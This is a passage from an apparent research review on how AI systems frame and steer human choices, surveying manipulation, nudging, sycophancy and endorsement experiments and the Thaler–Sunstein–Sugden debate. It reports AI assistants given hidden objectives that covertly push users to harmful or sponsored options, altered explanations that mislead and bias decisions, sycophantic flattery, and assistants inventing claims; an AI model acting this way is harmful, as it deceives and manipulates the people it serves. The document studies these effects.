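In the third task, people could invest money with the adversary over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version, which played 209 people, was designed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot early on to gain trust, then sharply less later. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, which played 155 people, was designed to equalize earnings and narrowed the gap, so the same method can serve different goals depending on what its designer picks.

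Dezfouli and colleagues gave the adversary control over much more than presentation. In the investment game, the adversary controlled the repayments, which are part of the outcome. In the first task, it controlled the timing of rewards, which determines what people learn about the squares. The second task comes closest to testing presentation alone, because the adversary changed only the order of events, and the effect was about two extra errors in 350 trials.

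*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studies a situation closer to what an assistant does. Participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI model gave them a recommendation and an explanation scoring how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a model of how people respond to such explanations, using 42 to 80 participants per task. They then searched for altered scores that would push people towards a chosen answer while still supporting the same recommendation.

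One set of altered explanations was designed to bias people's judgments against women, Black defendants or other groups. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw these explanations. In three of the four tasks, their decisions were significantly less fair on one of the two measures than those of people who saw ordinary explanations, and in the fourth the difference was marginal. Another set was designed to help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and it significantly improved accuracy in three of four tasks. People did not rate either set as significantly less transparent or useful than ordinary explanations.

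The recommendation stayed the same throughout, which makes this look like framing. But the altered scores no longer described how the AI model had reached its recommendation, so Li and Yin also misled people. A truthful assistant would have fewer explanations to search through, though it could still choose which true facts to emphasise.

### Assistants with a hidden objective

Conversation gives a system more ways to influence someone than a single explanation does. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants discussed hypothetical decisions with one of three assistants. The decisions were financial, such as a purchase, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation. The first assistant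 tried to benefit the participant. The second had a hidden objective to promote a particular harmful option. The third had such an objective and a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
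| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The financial figures above come from the results section, where the difference between the neutral assistant and the one with a hidden objective is 33 percentage points. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%, a difference of about 27 points. Either difference is substantial, and the tactics did not increase it. The choices were hypothetical, and the assistants could argue, flatter and occasionally invent facts, so the figures are probably higher than framing alone would produce.

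The helpfulness ratings matter more for what endorsement can show. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of participants found the neutral assistant helpful and 86.8% found the one with a hidden objective helpful, a ratio of 1.12. In the emotional scenarios the ratio was 1.01. A favourable rating was therefore almost no evidence of which of these two assistants a participant had used. Still, in the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those with the second assistant and 28.9% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though Sabour and colleagues hadn't asked about one.

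### Asking the convenient question

An AI system can steer choices through the questions it asks, even if it states nothing false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tests this on a small scale. One language model asks a simulated shopper a single question, and a separate recommender picks a product based on the answer. The recommender has no information about which product has a sponsor.

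In one of Li's examples, headphones A and B have the same battery life. B is more comfortable, and A is better on another feature. The shopper gives that other feature 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more to her, and she truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender then picks B, although A suits her much better. Someone who cares mostly about comfort would give the same answer, so a reader of the conversation couldn't tell which shopper got the wrong headphones.

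Li compared three kinds of instruction across 40 cases. With a neutral instruction to ask about a useful tradeoff, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. Adding a mild incentive, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but told the model to remain helpful, changed none of the choices. With a targeted instruction to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases. The targeted question made the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

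No human shoppers took part, and every case used the same simple template of two products and three features. The result shows that the wrong question can be enough to steer a recommendation. It doesn't show that commercial assistants ask such questions, and the result with the mild incentive is some evidence that a model won't start asking them merely because it knows who profits. A loop that rewarded sponsored sales could still find the targeted question by trial and error, but Li didn't test one. A 2026 book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues provides evidence that persuasion by an assistant influences real shoppers.

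### Ordinary defaults and rankings

Estimates of how much ordinary, untargeted frames change choices vary widely. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations for nudges of all kinds. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than changes to how the options were described.

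These averages may be much too high, because journals tend to publish nudges that worked. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the second estimate for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges published in academic journals with a full set of trials by two American nudge units, which test nudges for governments. The published nudges changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' nudges by 1.4.

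The critics are probably right that a typical nudge does little. But effects vary a lot between nudges, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, so a system that tries many frames and keeps the best one can move choices further than a typical nudge does. Suppose the effects of different frames average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a system tries 20 of them on enough people to identify the best, that frame will move choices by about 9 points on average.

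Defaults can have large effects even without such a search. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses data from an earlier experiment in which people picked one of several baskets of prizes and had to pay to look inside. People chose a certain basket with probability 0.51 when it had no label and 0.88 when it was the default, so the frame must have changed the choice in at least 37% of games. If the same share of insurance users followed whatever default they saw, accepting a default would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.7 under the assumptions of the 100-user example.

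Following the default was often sensible in that game, because the default was the basket with the most prizes. Average earnings rose from 161 points to 175 when people saw it. The default was therefore partly advice, like the tick from an assistant that has read the woman's medical records. A mere suggestion had less effect. When the game recommended one of six baskets at random at the start, people chose it with probability 0.37.

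The influence of a default can also wear off. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) report in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* that people deciding how much to take from a shared resource moved towards a default when they first saw it, but the effect faded over later rounds after the default was removed. People who choose insurance once a year have few such rounds.

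Rankings seem to matter mainly because people don't look at everything. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from a travel site that had shown some visitors hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not which of the clicked hotels they booked. An assistant that mentions two plans out of 47 has more control than a ranking does, because it determines which plans the user will look at.

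### Frames that arrive through the assistant

People increasingly let an AI assistant look through options for them, and the assistant may be more sensitive to framing than they are. In the basket game, Cherep and colleagues tested eight language models, the best of them from the generation of GPT-4o and o3-mini. Several chose the default every time. The models took the early suggestion with probabilities between 0.62 and 0.99, compared with 0.37 for people. A later article, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), reports that the newest reasoning models partly reduce the problem, but at a substantial cost.

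Small changes in how a default is worded can greatly change how often a model chooses it. Montero-Porras and colleagues gave seven models a pre-filled number in two games about shared resources. On average, this raised the probability of choosing that number by between 0.15 and 0.70, depending on the game and the sentence around the number. When the default was 26 units, which no sensible strategy recommends, GPT-5.4 chose it with probability 0.27 if the sentence called it "pre-selected" and 0.88 if the sentence called it "pre-filled", although both versions said the model could change it. Overall, the default had the least effect when the sentence most emphasised the freedom to choose. These were single decisions, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the GPT models, so an assistant that reasons before it buys may be less influenced by defaults.

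This gives sellers a way to reach the user through her assistant. Suppose an insurer's website preselects its most expensive gold plan, and the assistant recommends that plan because it is preselected. The user sees only the recommendation and believes the assistant compared the plans for her. Even if the company behind the assistant has no stake in her choice, the insurer has partly set her frame. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) have begun to use more than six million Etsy listings to measure presentation changes that influence AI agents without making the page much worse for people.

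### Strong frames, weak frames and missing measurements

The strongest effects in these studies come from defaults, control over which options or facts a person sees, and conversations with a hidden objective. Changing the order of events had little effect in the one experiment that isolated it, and a mild commercial incentive had no effect. The evidence on targeted questions is suggestive but comes from simulated shoppers.

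For assistants in everyday use, the most important unknown is the share of choices that depend on the frame, since that share determines how much evidence a user's acceptance can provide. It is also unclear how much more a frame tailored to each person shifts choices than the best single frame for everyone. Dezfouli and colleagues and Li and Yin compared their trained systems with random or ordinary presentations, so their results don't show how much tailoring adds. A company could measure this by giving some users tailored frames and others the best fixed frame, with the same options and facts.

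## Do people stand by choices made under a frame they did not pick?

People mostly stand by choices that an AI system steered. In the closest experiment, they did so about as often as people nobody had tried to persuade, so standing by a choice is weak evidence of how it was made. People can also defend choices they never made, and they often rate agreeable assistants highly. Regret is more informative, but many people with reason to regret a choice never do.

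### A book or a dollar

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles and expected to receive it. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more or less likely to suit a reader than any other.

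The January 2026 experiment compared three ways of shopping:

- Search: an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- Neutral chat: an assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own description of each.
- Persuasive chat: an assistant with the same display and secret instructions to talk people into the sponsored book.

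The February experiment added two versions of the persuasive assistant. One group read a warning that the assistant would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The other group talked to an assistant instructed to hide its intent. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, served as the assistant, and their results did not differ significantly.

After choosing, participants answered a survey and could trade the book for one dollar. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them make the same decision again.

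| | Search | Neutral chat | Persuasive chat | Persuasive, with labels | Persuasive, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
| Kept the book over $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
| Change in keeping after the debriefing (points) | −1.2 | −3.2 | −5.2 | −5.0 | −5.2 |
| Reported noticing bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 39.9% | 14.6% |

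Putting the sponsored book first made little difference. People chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time with the neutral chat assistant, which is not significantly more than the 22.4% with search. Random picking would give 20%. Persuasion added 34 percentage points, raising the share to about 61%. So of every 61 people who took a sponsored book from the persuasive assistant, at least 34 would have chosen differently with the neutral one. The warning and labels reduced the share by about six points, which was not significant. The assistant that hid its intent led fewer people to choose sponsored books, but still far more than the neutral one did.

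The persuasive assistants worked mainly through wording. In the original persuasive chat, the assistant wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, praised it almost every time and often tied it to the reader's stated tastes. It often gave the other books caveats or one flat line. The assistant that hid its intent wrote only 29 more words about a sponsored book. Conversations in which the assistant disparaged the other books more were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the models picked their own tactics. Besides framing the choice, the assistants often made claims that the catalogue could not confirm, such as a book's supposed cultural importance, though they rarely contradicted the catalogue.

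### Keeping the book

If persuasion had left people with books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar instead. The keep rate would have been about 25% if the 34 in 100 people whom the persuasive assistant moved had kept their books half as often as users of the neutral chat. It was 37.6%, slightly higher than in the neutral chat, and no two conditions differed significantly. Whether a reader kept her book was therefore not evidence of whether the assistant had steered her.

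Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created genuine conviction. They may be right, but the only alternative they offered readers was a dollar. A reader could prefer a sponsored thriller to a dollar and still like one of the other four books better. Offering to swap the book for another on the same list would have been a better test. Similarly, if the woman in the insurance example keeps Gold when the alternative is no insurance, this doesn't show that Gold is better for her than Bronze.

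Unlike the survey, the choice between the book and a dollar had something at stake. Participants in every condition rated their likelihood of reading the book within a month above 4 out of 5 on average. Yet about two thirds took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Confidence that the book was a good fit was nearly the same in all five conditions, between 3.76 and 3.85 out of 5. Satisfaction was somewhat higher with the neutral assistant than with search, but nearly the same with the persuasive assistant (4.16) as with the neutral one (4.19).

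It is also unclear whether the steered readers lost anything. The promoted book was picked at random from the five, so the steering could have harmed only readers who would have been able to tell from neutral descriptions which book suited them best. The experiment doesn't separate these readers from the rest. A real shop would have no reason to pick at random, and could promote whichever books earned it the most.

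### After the debriefing

In each persuasive condition, the debriefing lowered the share of readers who kept their books by about five percentage points, from a little over a third. In the persuasive chat, about 152 people kept the book at first. After the debriefing, 26 of them took the dollar and 5 other people switched from the dollar to the book, for a net loss of 21, or about one in seven of those who had first kept it.

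Some of these readers may have changed their minds about the book. If a reader chose it because the assistant praised it, and then learned that the assistant would have praised any sponsored book, she had good reason to expect less of it. Others may have refused the book because they resented the manipulation.

The results from the neutral chat suggest that resentment played a large part. Its assistant had barely changed anyone's choice and had given no special praise that readers could now discount. Yet the number of keepers fell by a net 11%, compared with 14% in the persuasive chat and 4% in search. The groups are small, and the gap between 11% and 14% could easily be chance. But the fall seems to depend more on people hearing that a chat assistant had carried sponsored products than on how much the assistant had influenced their choices.

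The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the warning and the labels, so learning that the book was sponsored can't fully explain it. Salvi and colleagues point out that the debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which told people more than the labels had. That description was also a frame, and fewer people might have given up their books if the debriefing had called the same assistant "a bookseller with favourites".

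After the debriefing, 32.4% of readers in the persuasive chat and 31.8% of those using search still wanted their books. An observer who saw only these final decisions couldn't have told the two groups apart.

### Noticing the steering

Most people did not notice that the assistant was promoting sponsored books. When the survey asked whether they had seen any bias in the recommendations, only 22.3% of those in the persuasive chat said yes. Of the books they said the assistant seemed to favour, 80% were sponsored. When the assistant was told to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias, close to the rates for search and the neutral chat.

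A user's report that she noticed no bias is almost no evidence that the chat was neutral, because about 78% of people in the persuasive chat reported no bias, compared with 89% in the neutral chat. A report of bias is somewhat better evidence of persuasion, because it was about twice as common in the persuasive chat.

Even with a warning and visible labels, 60% of readers reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. Some readers may also have noticed the promotion but not called it bias, because the assistant had been open about it. The answers don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, most readers in this group chose a sponsored book.

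### Reasons for choices people did not make

People can usually explain their choices, but experiments on "choice blindness" cast doubt on whether a good explanation shows that a choice was their own. In-Mind's *It's your choice!* describes the original experiment, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. Participants chose between two faces, then looked at the chosen face and explained why they had picked it. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenters secretly showed them the face they had rejected. Participants detected only 26% of these swaps.

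The effect also occurs with opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey about moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. In the discussion afterwards, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just written. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers on disputed policies to match the opposing coalition during a Swedish election campaign. Voters detected at most 22% of the changes.

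An Argentine version found a weaker effect. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports that participants in its first experiment detected 40% of the altered answers they had to justify. None of those who started with a preferred presidential candidate switched candidates. Still, 48 of the 56 participants accepted at least one altered answer, and those who noticed something wrong assumed the mistake was their own. A person's vote may well be more stable than their answer to any single policy question.

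Some participants may notice the swap and say nothing. In-Mind gives a reason to doubt this: many people reported one swap and missed the others, which would be odd if they were only being polite. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues) presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that some people detect swaps covertly. If so, fewer people miss the swaps than the detection rates suggest. But the rates don't overstate how often people go along with a choice they didn't make, which matters more here because a company sees only what its users do and say.

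One explanation is that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about their survey answers made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the other side's candidates, at least for a while. The article suggests that they inferred their reasons from the answers they seemed to have given.

Choice blindness can also affect the ratings that companies use to train AI systems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers and swapped their picks in 200 trials. Some people who did not identify the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original pick, so they seem to have kept some memory of it. But if raters don't object, the company still records the wrong preference.

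Swapping someone's answer is deception, whereas an assistant that preselects a plan swaps nothing. The experiments are still relevant because of the reasons people give. Suppose the woman says she took Gold because it caps her share of the bills at $1,000. That may have convinced her, or she may have thought of it after finding Gold ticked. If the assistant had ticked Bronze, she might have said just as fluently that she didn't want to pay $150 more every month. Because she could give a sensible reason for either plan, her reason is poor evidence of what produced her choice.

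### Defaults that people know about

Participants in choice-blindness studies don't know about the swap, but people might correct for a frame if they were told about it. The best-known test of this uses advance directives, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they become too ill to say so. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked participants to complete a hypothetical directive with a randomly assigned default, either to accept life-prolonging treatment or to refuse it.

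The researchers told half of the participants about the defaults before they filled in the form and the other half afterwards. Everyone then filled it in again without defaults. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, the defaults had not changed people's general preference for comfort, but they had changed choices about specific treatments. They still influenced those choices on the second form, whether or not people had known about them from the start.

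This is a harder test of endorsement than the book experiment, because the two groups had opposite defaults. After learning about the defaults, people chose again on a blank form and still leaned towards the treatment decision they had started with. The defaults can't have moved everyone towards what was better for them, unless each one happened to suit the people randomly assigned to it. The choices were hypothetical, though, and most people have never thought about specific treatments such as a feeding tube, so they may have had no earlier preference to return to.

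Disclosing a default sometimes makes people more likely to follow it. In an experiment with 623 people, reported in *Nudging* (2023), more participants followed a default when the researchers told them about it. The effect appeared only among people who took their time over the decision, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain it. They may have read the disclosure as a sign of honesty and taken the default as advice.

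How people learn about a default can affect how they judge it. The American Marketing Association's *Managing Defaults* describes an experiment in which a landlord included energy-saving amenities in the rent by default, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. Disclosing the landlord's purpose affected how ethical people thought the default was. There is also some evidence that people think worse of whoever set a default if they learn about it only after choosing. This fits the fall after Salvi and colleagues' debriefing, and is another reason to doubt that people who withdraw their approval are judging only the option.

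### Ratings of agreeable assistants

An assistant can also earn approval by agreeing with its users. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, both when they read hypothetical exchanges and when they talked to the model. They also considered the sycophantic model more competent and more moral.

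People still prefer a sycophantic assistant after trying others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So people seem to know to some extent what they are choosing, and a company that reports only how many users return would miss the difference between feeling understood and getting useful advice.

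But more flattery doesn't always bring better ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings rose from critical answers to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell once the answers became plainly sycophantic. Warmth ratings mostly followed the same pattern. The fall seemed smaller for some personal conflicts, where people may most want someone on their side.

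*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. The ordinary assistant got the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one got 3.76 and 3.73. People felt less respected by the objective assistant than by even the most sycophantic one. The objective assistant was also more likely than the ordinary one to make them less confident in their opinions, though the evidence that the four assistants differed overall on this was uncertain.

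These results suggest that people rate assistants lower for crude flattery and higher for mild agreement. An assistant can therefore get good ratings by sounding supportive without overdoing it, and people can't easily distinguish that from good service. The objective assistant's low scores are harder to interpret. People may have rated it lower because it was more accurate, or it may just have been curt, which is a real fault.

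### Thumbs-up and regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied everyday conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, list Anthropic as their affiliation. The team looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace her moral judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to hand over important personal decisions. In one common pattern, users asked what to write to a partner and sent the assistant's text almost unchanged.

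Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe form, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076%. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A language model classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

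The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This pattern held across subject areas. A thumbs-up was therefore, if anything, slight evidence of potential for distortion.

These users chose to leave ratings and may differ from those who didn't. Nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question, and people who want agreement may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. High ratings also don't prove that the users were worse off. A person may have good reasons to let an assistant write an awkward message, just as the woman may sensibly let it choose her health plan. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect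 a lasting human wish to defer.

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Among these, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had handed over a decision or value judgment and it had gone wrong, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Some of the users with false beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

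The low ratings for decisions that went wrong are less informative than they look. The classifier often identified these cases from regret that users expressed in the conversation, for instance by saying that a message they had sent didn't sound like them. Users who say they regret following the assistant would be expected to give it a thumbs-down, so the result doesn't show that ratings can be used to find bad outcomes among users who haven't complained.

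A rating given at the time mainly reflects how the conversation felt and whether the user got what she came for. Later regret is better evidence about her welfare, because by then she has usually seen some of the consequences. But the absence of complaints is weak evidence that things went well, because users who still believe something false don't yet know they have anything to regret, and others may never return to say so.

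Regret can also mislead when the outcome depended on luck. Suppose the assistant steers the woman to Bronze, and she then has $4,000 of medical bills. She pays $1,200 more than she would have under Gold and wishes she had chosen differently. If such a year was unlikely, Bronze may still have been a sensible choice. If she has $500 of bills instead, she saves $1,800 and is grateful to the assistant, even though it may have recommended Bronze for the commission. Regret and gratitude would be more useful as evidence if measured across many users, because much of the luck would average out.

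### Ranking the five kinds of endorsement

These experiments let us roughly rank four of the five kinds of endorsement by how well they separate steered from unsteered choices, though even the best does so only weakly. The fifth kind, consent beforehand, has not been tested.

1. Approval after disclosure. Of the readers who first kept their book, 92% of those who had used search kept it again after the debriefing, compared with 83% of those who had talked to the persuasive assistant. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of search. Withdrawn approval is better evidence, since it was about twice as common after persuasion. But some people withdrew approval after the neutral chat too, and the people with opposite medical defaults went on leaning in opposite directions.

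2. Failure to opt out. Readers kept their books about equally often with and without persuasion. Taking the dollar was easy, so inertia can't explain much of this. With an ordinary default, where opting out takes effort, staying put is probably even weaker evidence.

3. Satisfaction afterwards. Readers were about as satisfied with the persuasive assistant as with the neutral one. In the earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, helpfulness ratings slightly favoured the neutral assistant over one with a hidden objective. But ratings can also point the wrong way, as they do with mild sycophancy and with the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged.

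4. The choice itself. Steering works by changing the choice, so this sign is the most exposed to it. Readers were 2.3 times as likely to choose a sponsored book with the persuasive assistant as with the neutral one. As with a refused default, choosing a book that the assistant didn't promote is better evidence.

The ranking leaves out prior consent because no one in these experiments was asked to agree to being steered. The readers who got a warning come closest, and more than half of them still chose a sponsored book, but a warning isn't a request for permission. Consent has an advantage over the other four signs because people give it before the frame can influence them.

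## Does "better off, as judged by themselves" supply a standard?

Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make choosers better off, as judged by themselves. This test works well when people knew what they wanted before the nudge. When the nudge produced the judgment, opposite outcomes can both pass the test for the same person. An AI system that can choose among many frames can create more such cases.

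### What the test is for

The phrase "better off, as judged by themselves" and close variants recur throughout *Nudge*. Thaler and Sunstein write that better choice architecture could improve people's lives as judged by their own preferences, "not those of some bureaucrat". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, takes such passages as an attempt to head off the charge of paternalism and argues that the attempt fails.

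Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, answers that he and Thaler never meant to rebut the charge of paternalism, because they accept a mild form of it. The test is meant to "discipline the content of paternalistic interventions". His model is a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination, and the device finds a better route than the driver would have found alone. Sugden replies that if road atlases, car mechanics and gardeners also count as paternalistic, the word no longer means much.

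Sunstein is less clear about how much a chooser's approval proves. He writes that the "lodestar" is people's own judgments. In the next sentence, he writes that it is welfare, and that people's judgments are a good but imperfect way to test for it. A user who is glad to have the Gold plan is better off by definition if judgments are the standard, but if they are only evidence of welfare, her gladness could be strong evidence or worthless. Sugden suggests reconciling the two sentences by reading them as a rule that choice architects must follow people's judgments because those judgments are an excellent guide to welfare. But the rule is then hard to justify wherever the frame-setter produced the judgments.

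### Someone has to set the frame

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that when people's preferences are ill-formed, "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reconstruct the reasoning from the cafeteria example. The cafeteria's director might try to give customers whatever they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein call this incoherent, because customers whose choices depend on how the food is arranged have no firm preferences until she arranges it. They conclude that the only reasonable option left is to arrange it for the customers' good.

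The argument shows that somebody has to list one plan first, but not that a person who takes that plan has confirmed that it suits her. If customers take whatever is in front, they would have taken the cake had it been there, so their choice of fruit shows little about whether fruit was better for them. Thaler and Sunstein's case that steering is unavoidable depends on customers lacking firm preferences, but their test of whether the steering was good depends on customers having judgments of their own.

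An assistant also has more freedom than the argument suggests. It has to open the conversation somehow, but it doesn't have to test hundreds of openings and keep the one that sells the most Gold plans. It could present the options in random order. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would want a cafeteria that arranged its food at random, but a random order would at least let outsiders use Goldin and Reck's method to learn something from people's choices. A contributor to the online magazine Cato Unbound adds that presenting paternalism as inevitable is itself a framing, because people tend to accept a problem as it is described to them.

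### Sugden's objection

According to Sugden, "as judged by themselves" has two possible meanings, and Thaler and Sunstein switch between them.

On the narrower meaning, the test applies to people who admit to a self-control problem. *Nudge* describes a dinner party at which Thaler noticed his guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him. This was a nudge because they could presumably still have gone to the kitchen for more, and they evidently wanted it. Sugden accepts the test in cases like this but thinks they are much less common than behavioural economists assume.

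Sugden imagines a questionnaire for Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually takes the cake anyway. She could answer that she always goes in resolved to avoid cake and can't resist it. She could instead say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that she'll eat better in a few years, that her friends eat the same things, or that her fat grandparents lived long lives. An expert might see a bias behind each of these reasons, but Jane doesn't, so by her own judgment the cake wasn't a mistake. Sugden didn't run the questionnaire. His guess that few people would blame their self-control rests on general psychology and "casual social experience".

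The broader meaning covers far more people. It relies on a latent preference, the one a person would reveal with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A man who has eaten fatty food for years without worrying about his heart might have a latent preference for vegetables. But this judgment of his is hypothetical, and in practice an expert supplies it. Sugden points out that Thaler and Sunstein, in discussing obesity, take it as obvious that obesity is bad for people and infer that people must have reasoned badly, without identifying any particular error of reasoning.

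Infante and colleagues say this approach assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has stable preferences that no frame can alter, but the shell's biases keep it from acting on them. The researchers think psychology gives no support for such an agent. They cite an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. There is also no reason to assume that a person who made no errors would be immune to frames. If error-free customers still take more of whatever food is in front, cafeteria managers can't use their choices to decide what to put there.

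Infante and colleagues allow some exceptions. Energy suppliers in some markets sell the same product under different tariffs. We can safely assume that customers would rather pay less for it, so a customer who pays more has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, an assistant that steers the woman in the insurance example away from the second Gold plan, which costs more for the same cover, is helping her by any plausible standard. The choice between Gold and Bronze is harder because it depends partly on how much she minds the risk of a large bill.

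### Edna, Ted, Mary and Thomas

Sunstein replies by sorting nudges into three classes.

1. The chooser has a clear prior preference. Edna, a professor, thinks that joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it. The university starts enrolling staff automatically, and she is very glad.

2. The chooser acknowledges a self-control problem. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. The government requires graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. He can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and he is glad.

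3. The nudge makes the preference. Mary's default is a Bronze health plan, and she prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world her default is Gold, and she prefers that. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, emphasising what he could lose without it, and he agrees. In a parallel world the doctor advises against it, emphasising what he could lose by having it, and he agrees with that too.

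Economists call preferences like those of Mary and Thomas endogenous, meaning that the frame under evaluation produced or changed them.

Sunstein and Sugden agree that Edna and Ted pass the test, but disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% agreed, most only "somewhat". Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life and any problem "large or small", and that its opening words, "Many people believe", are a classic nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a panic button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900, although the share over a year would be higher and some people who need the button won't press it. Neither figure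 is much evidence about insurance, where few people would blame temptation for choosing the wrong deductible.

Sunstein also cites surveys in several countries in which strong majorities supported nudges towards healthy lifestyles. Sugden accepts the surveys but thinks many respondents may want the nudges for other people, and put up with being nudged themselves as a minor inconvenience.

Mary is the harder case because she would be content with either plan. Her contentment therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't show which plan is better for her. Sunstein largely concedes this. He says the test gives no unique answer for people like her, and that "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which means asking directly which plan makes her life go better. He also mentions the possibility of looking at what informed people select when they choose actively.

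But he thinks the test still limits what choice architects may do. His example is Gretchen, who likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria. The employer makes salad and fruit more prominent, and she now chooses those and likes them too. If she hadn't liked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test.

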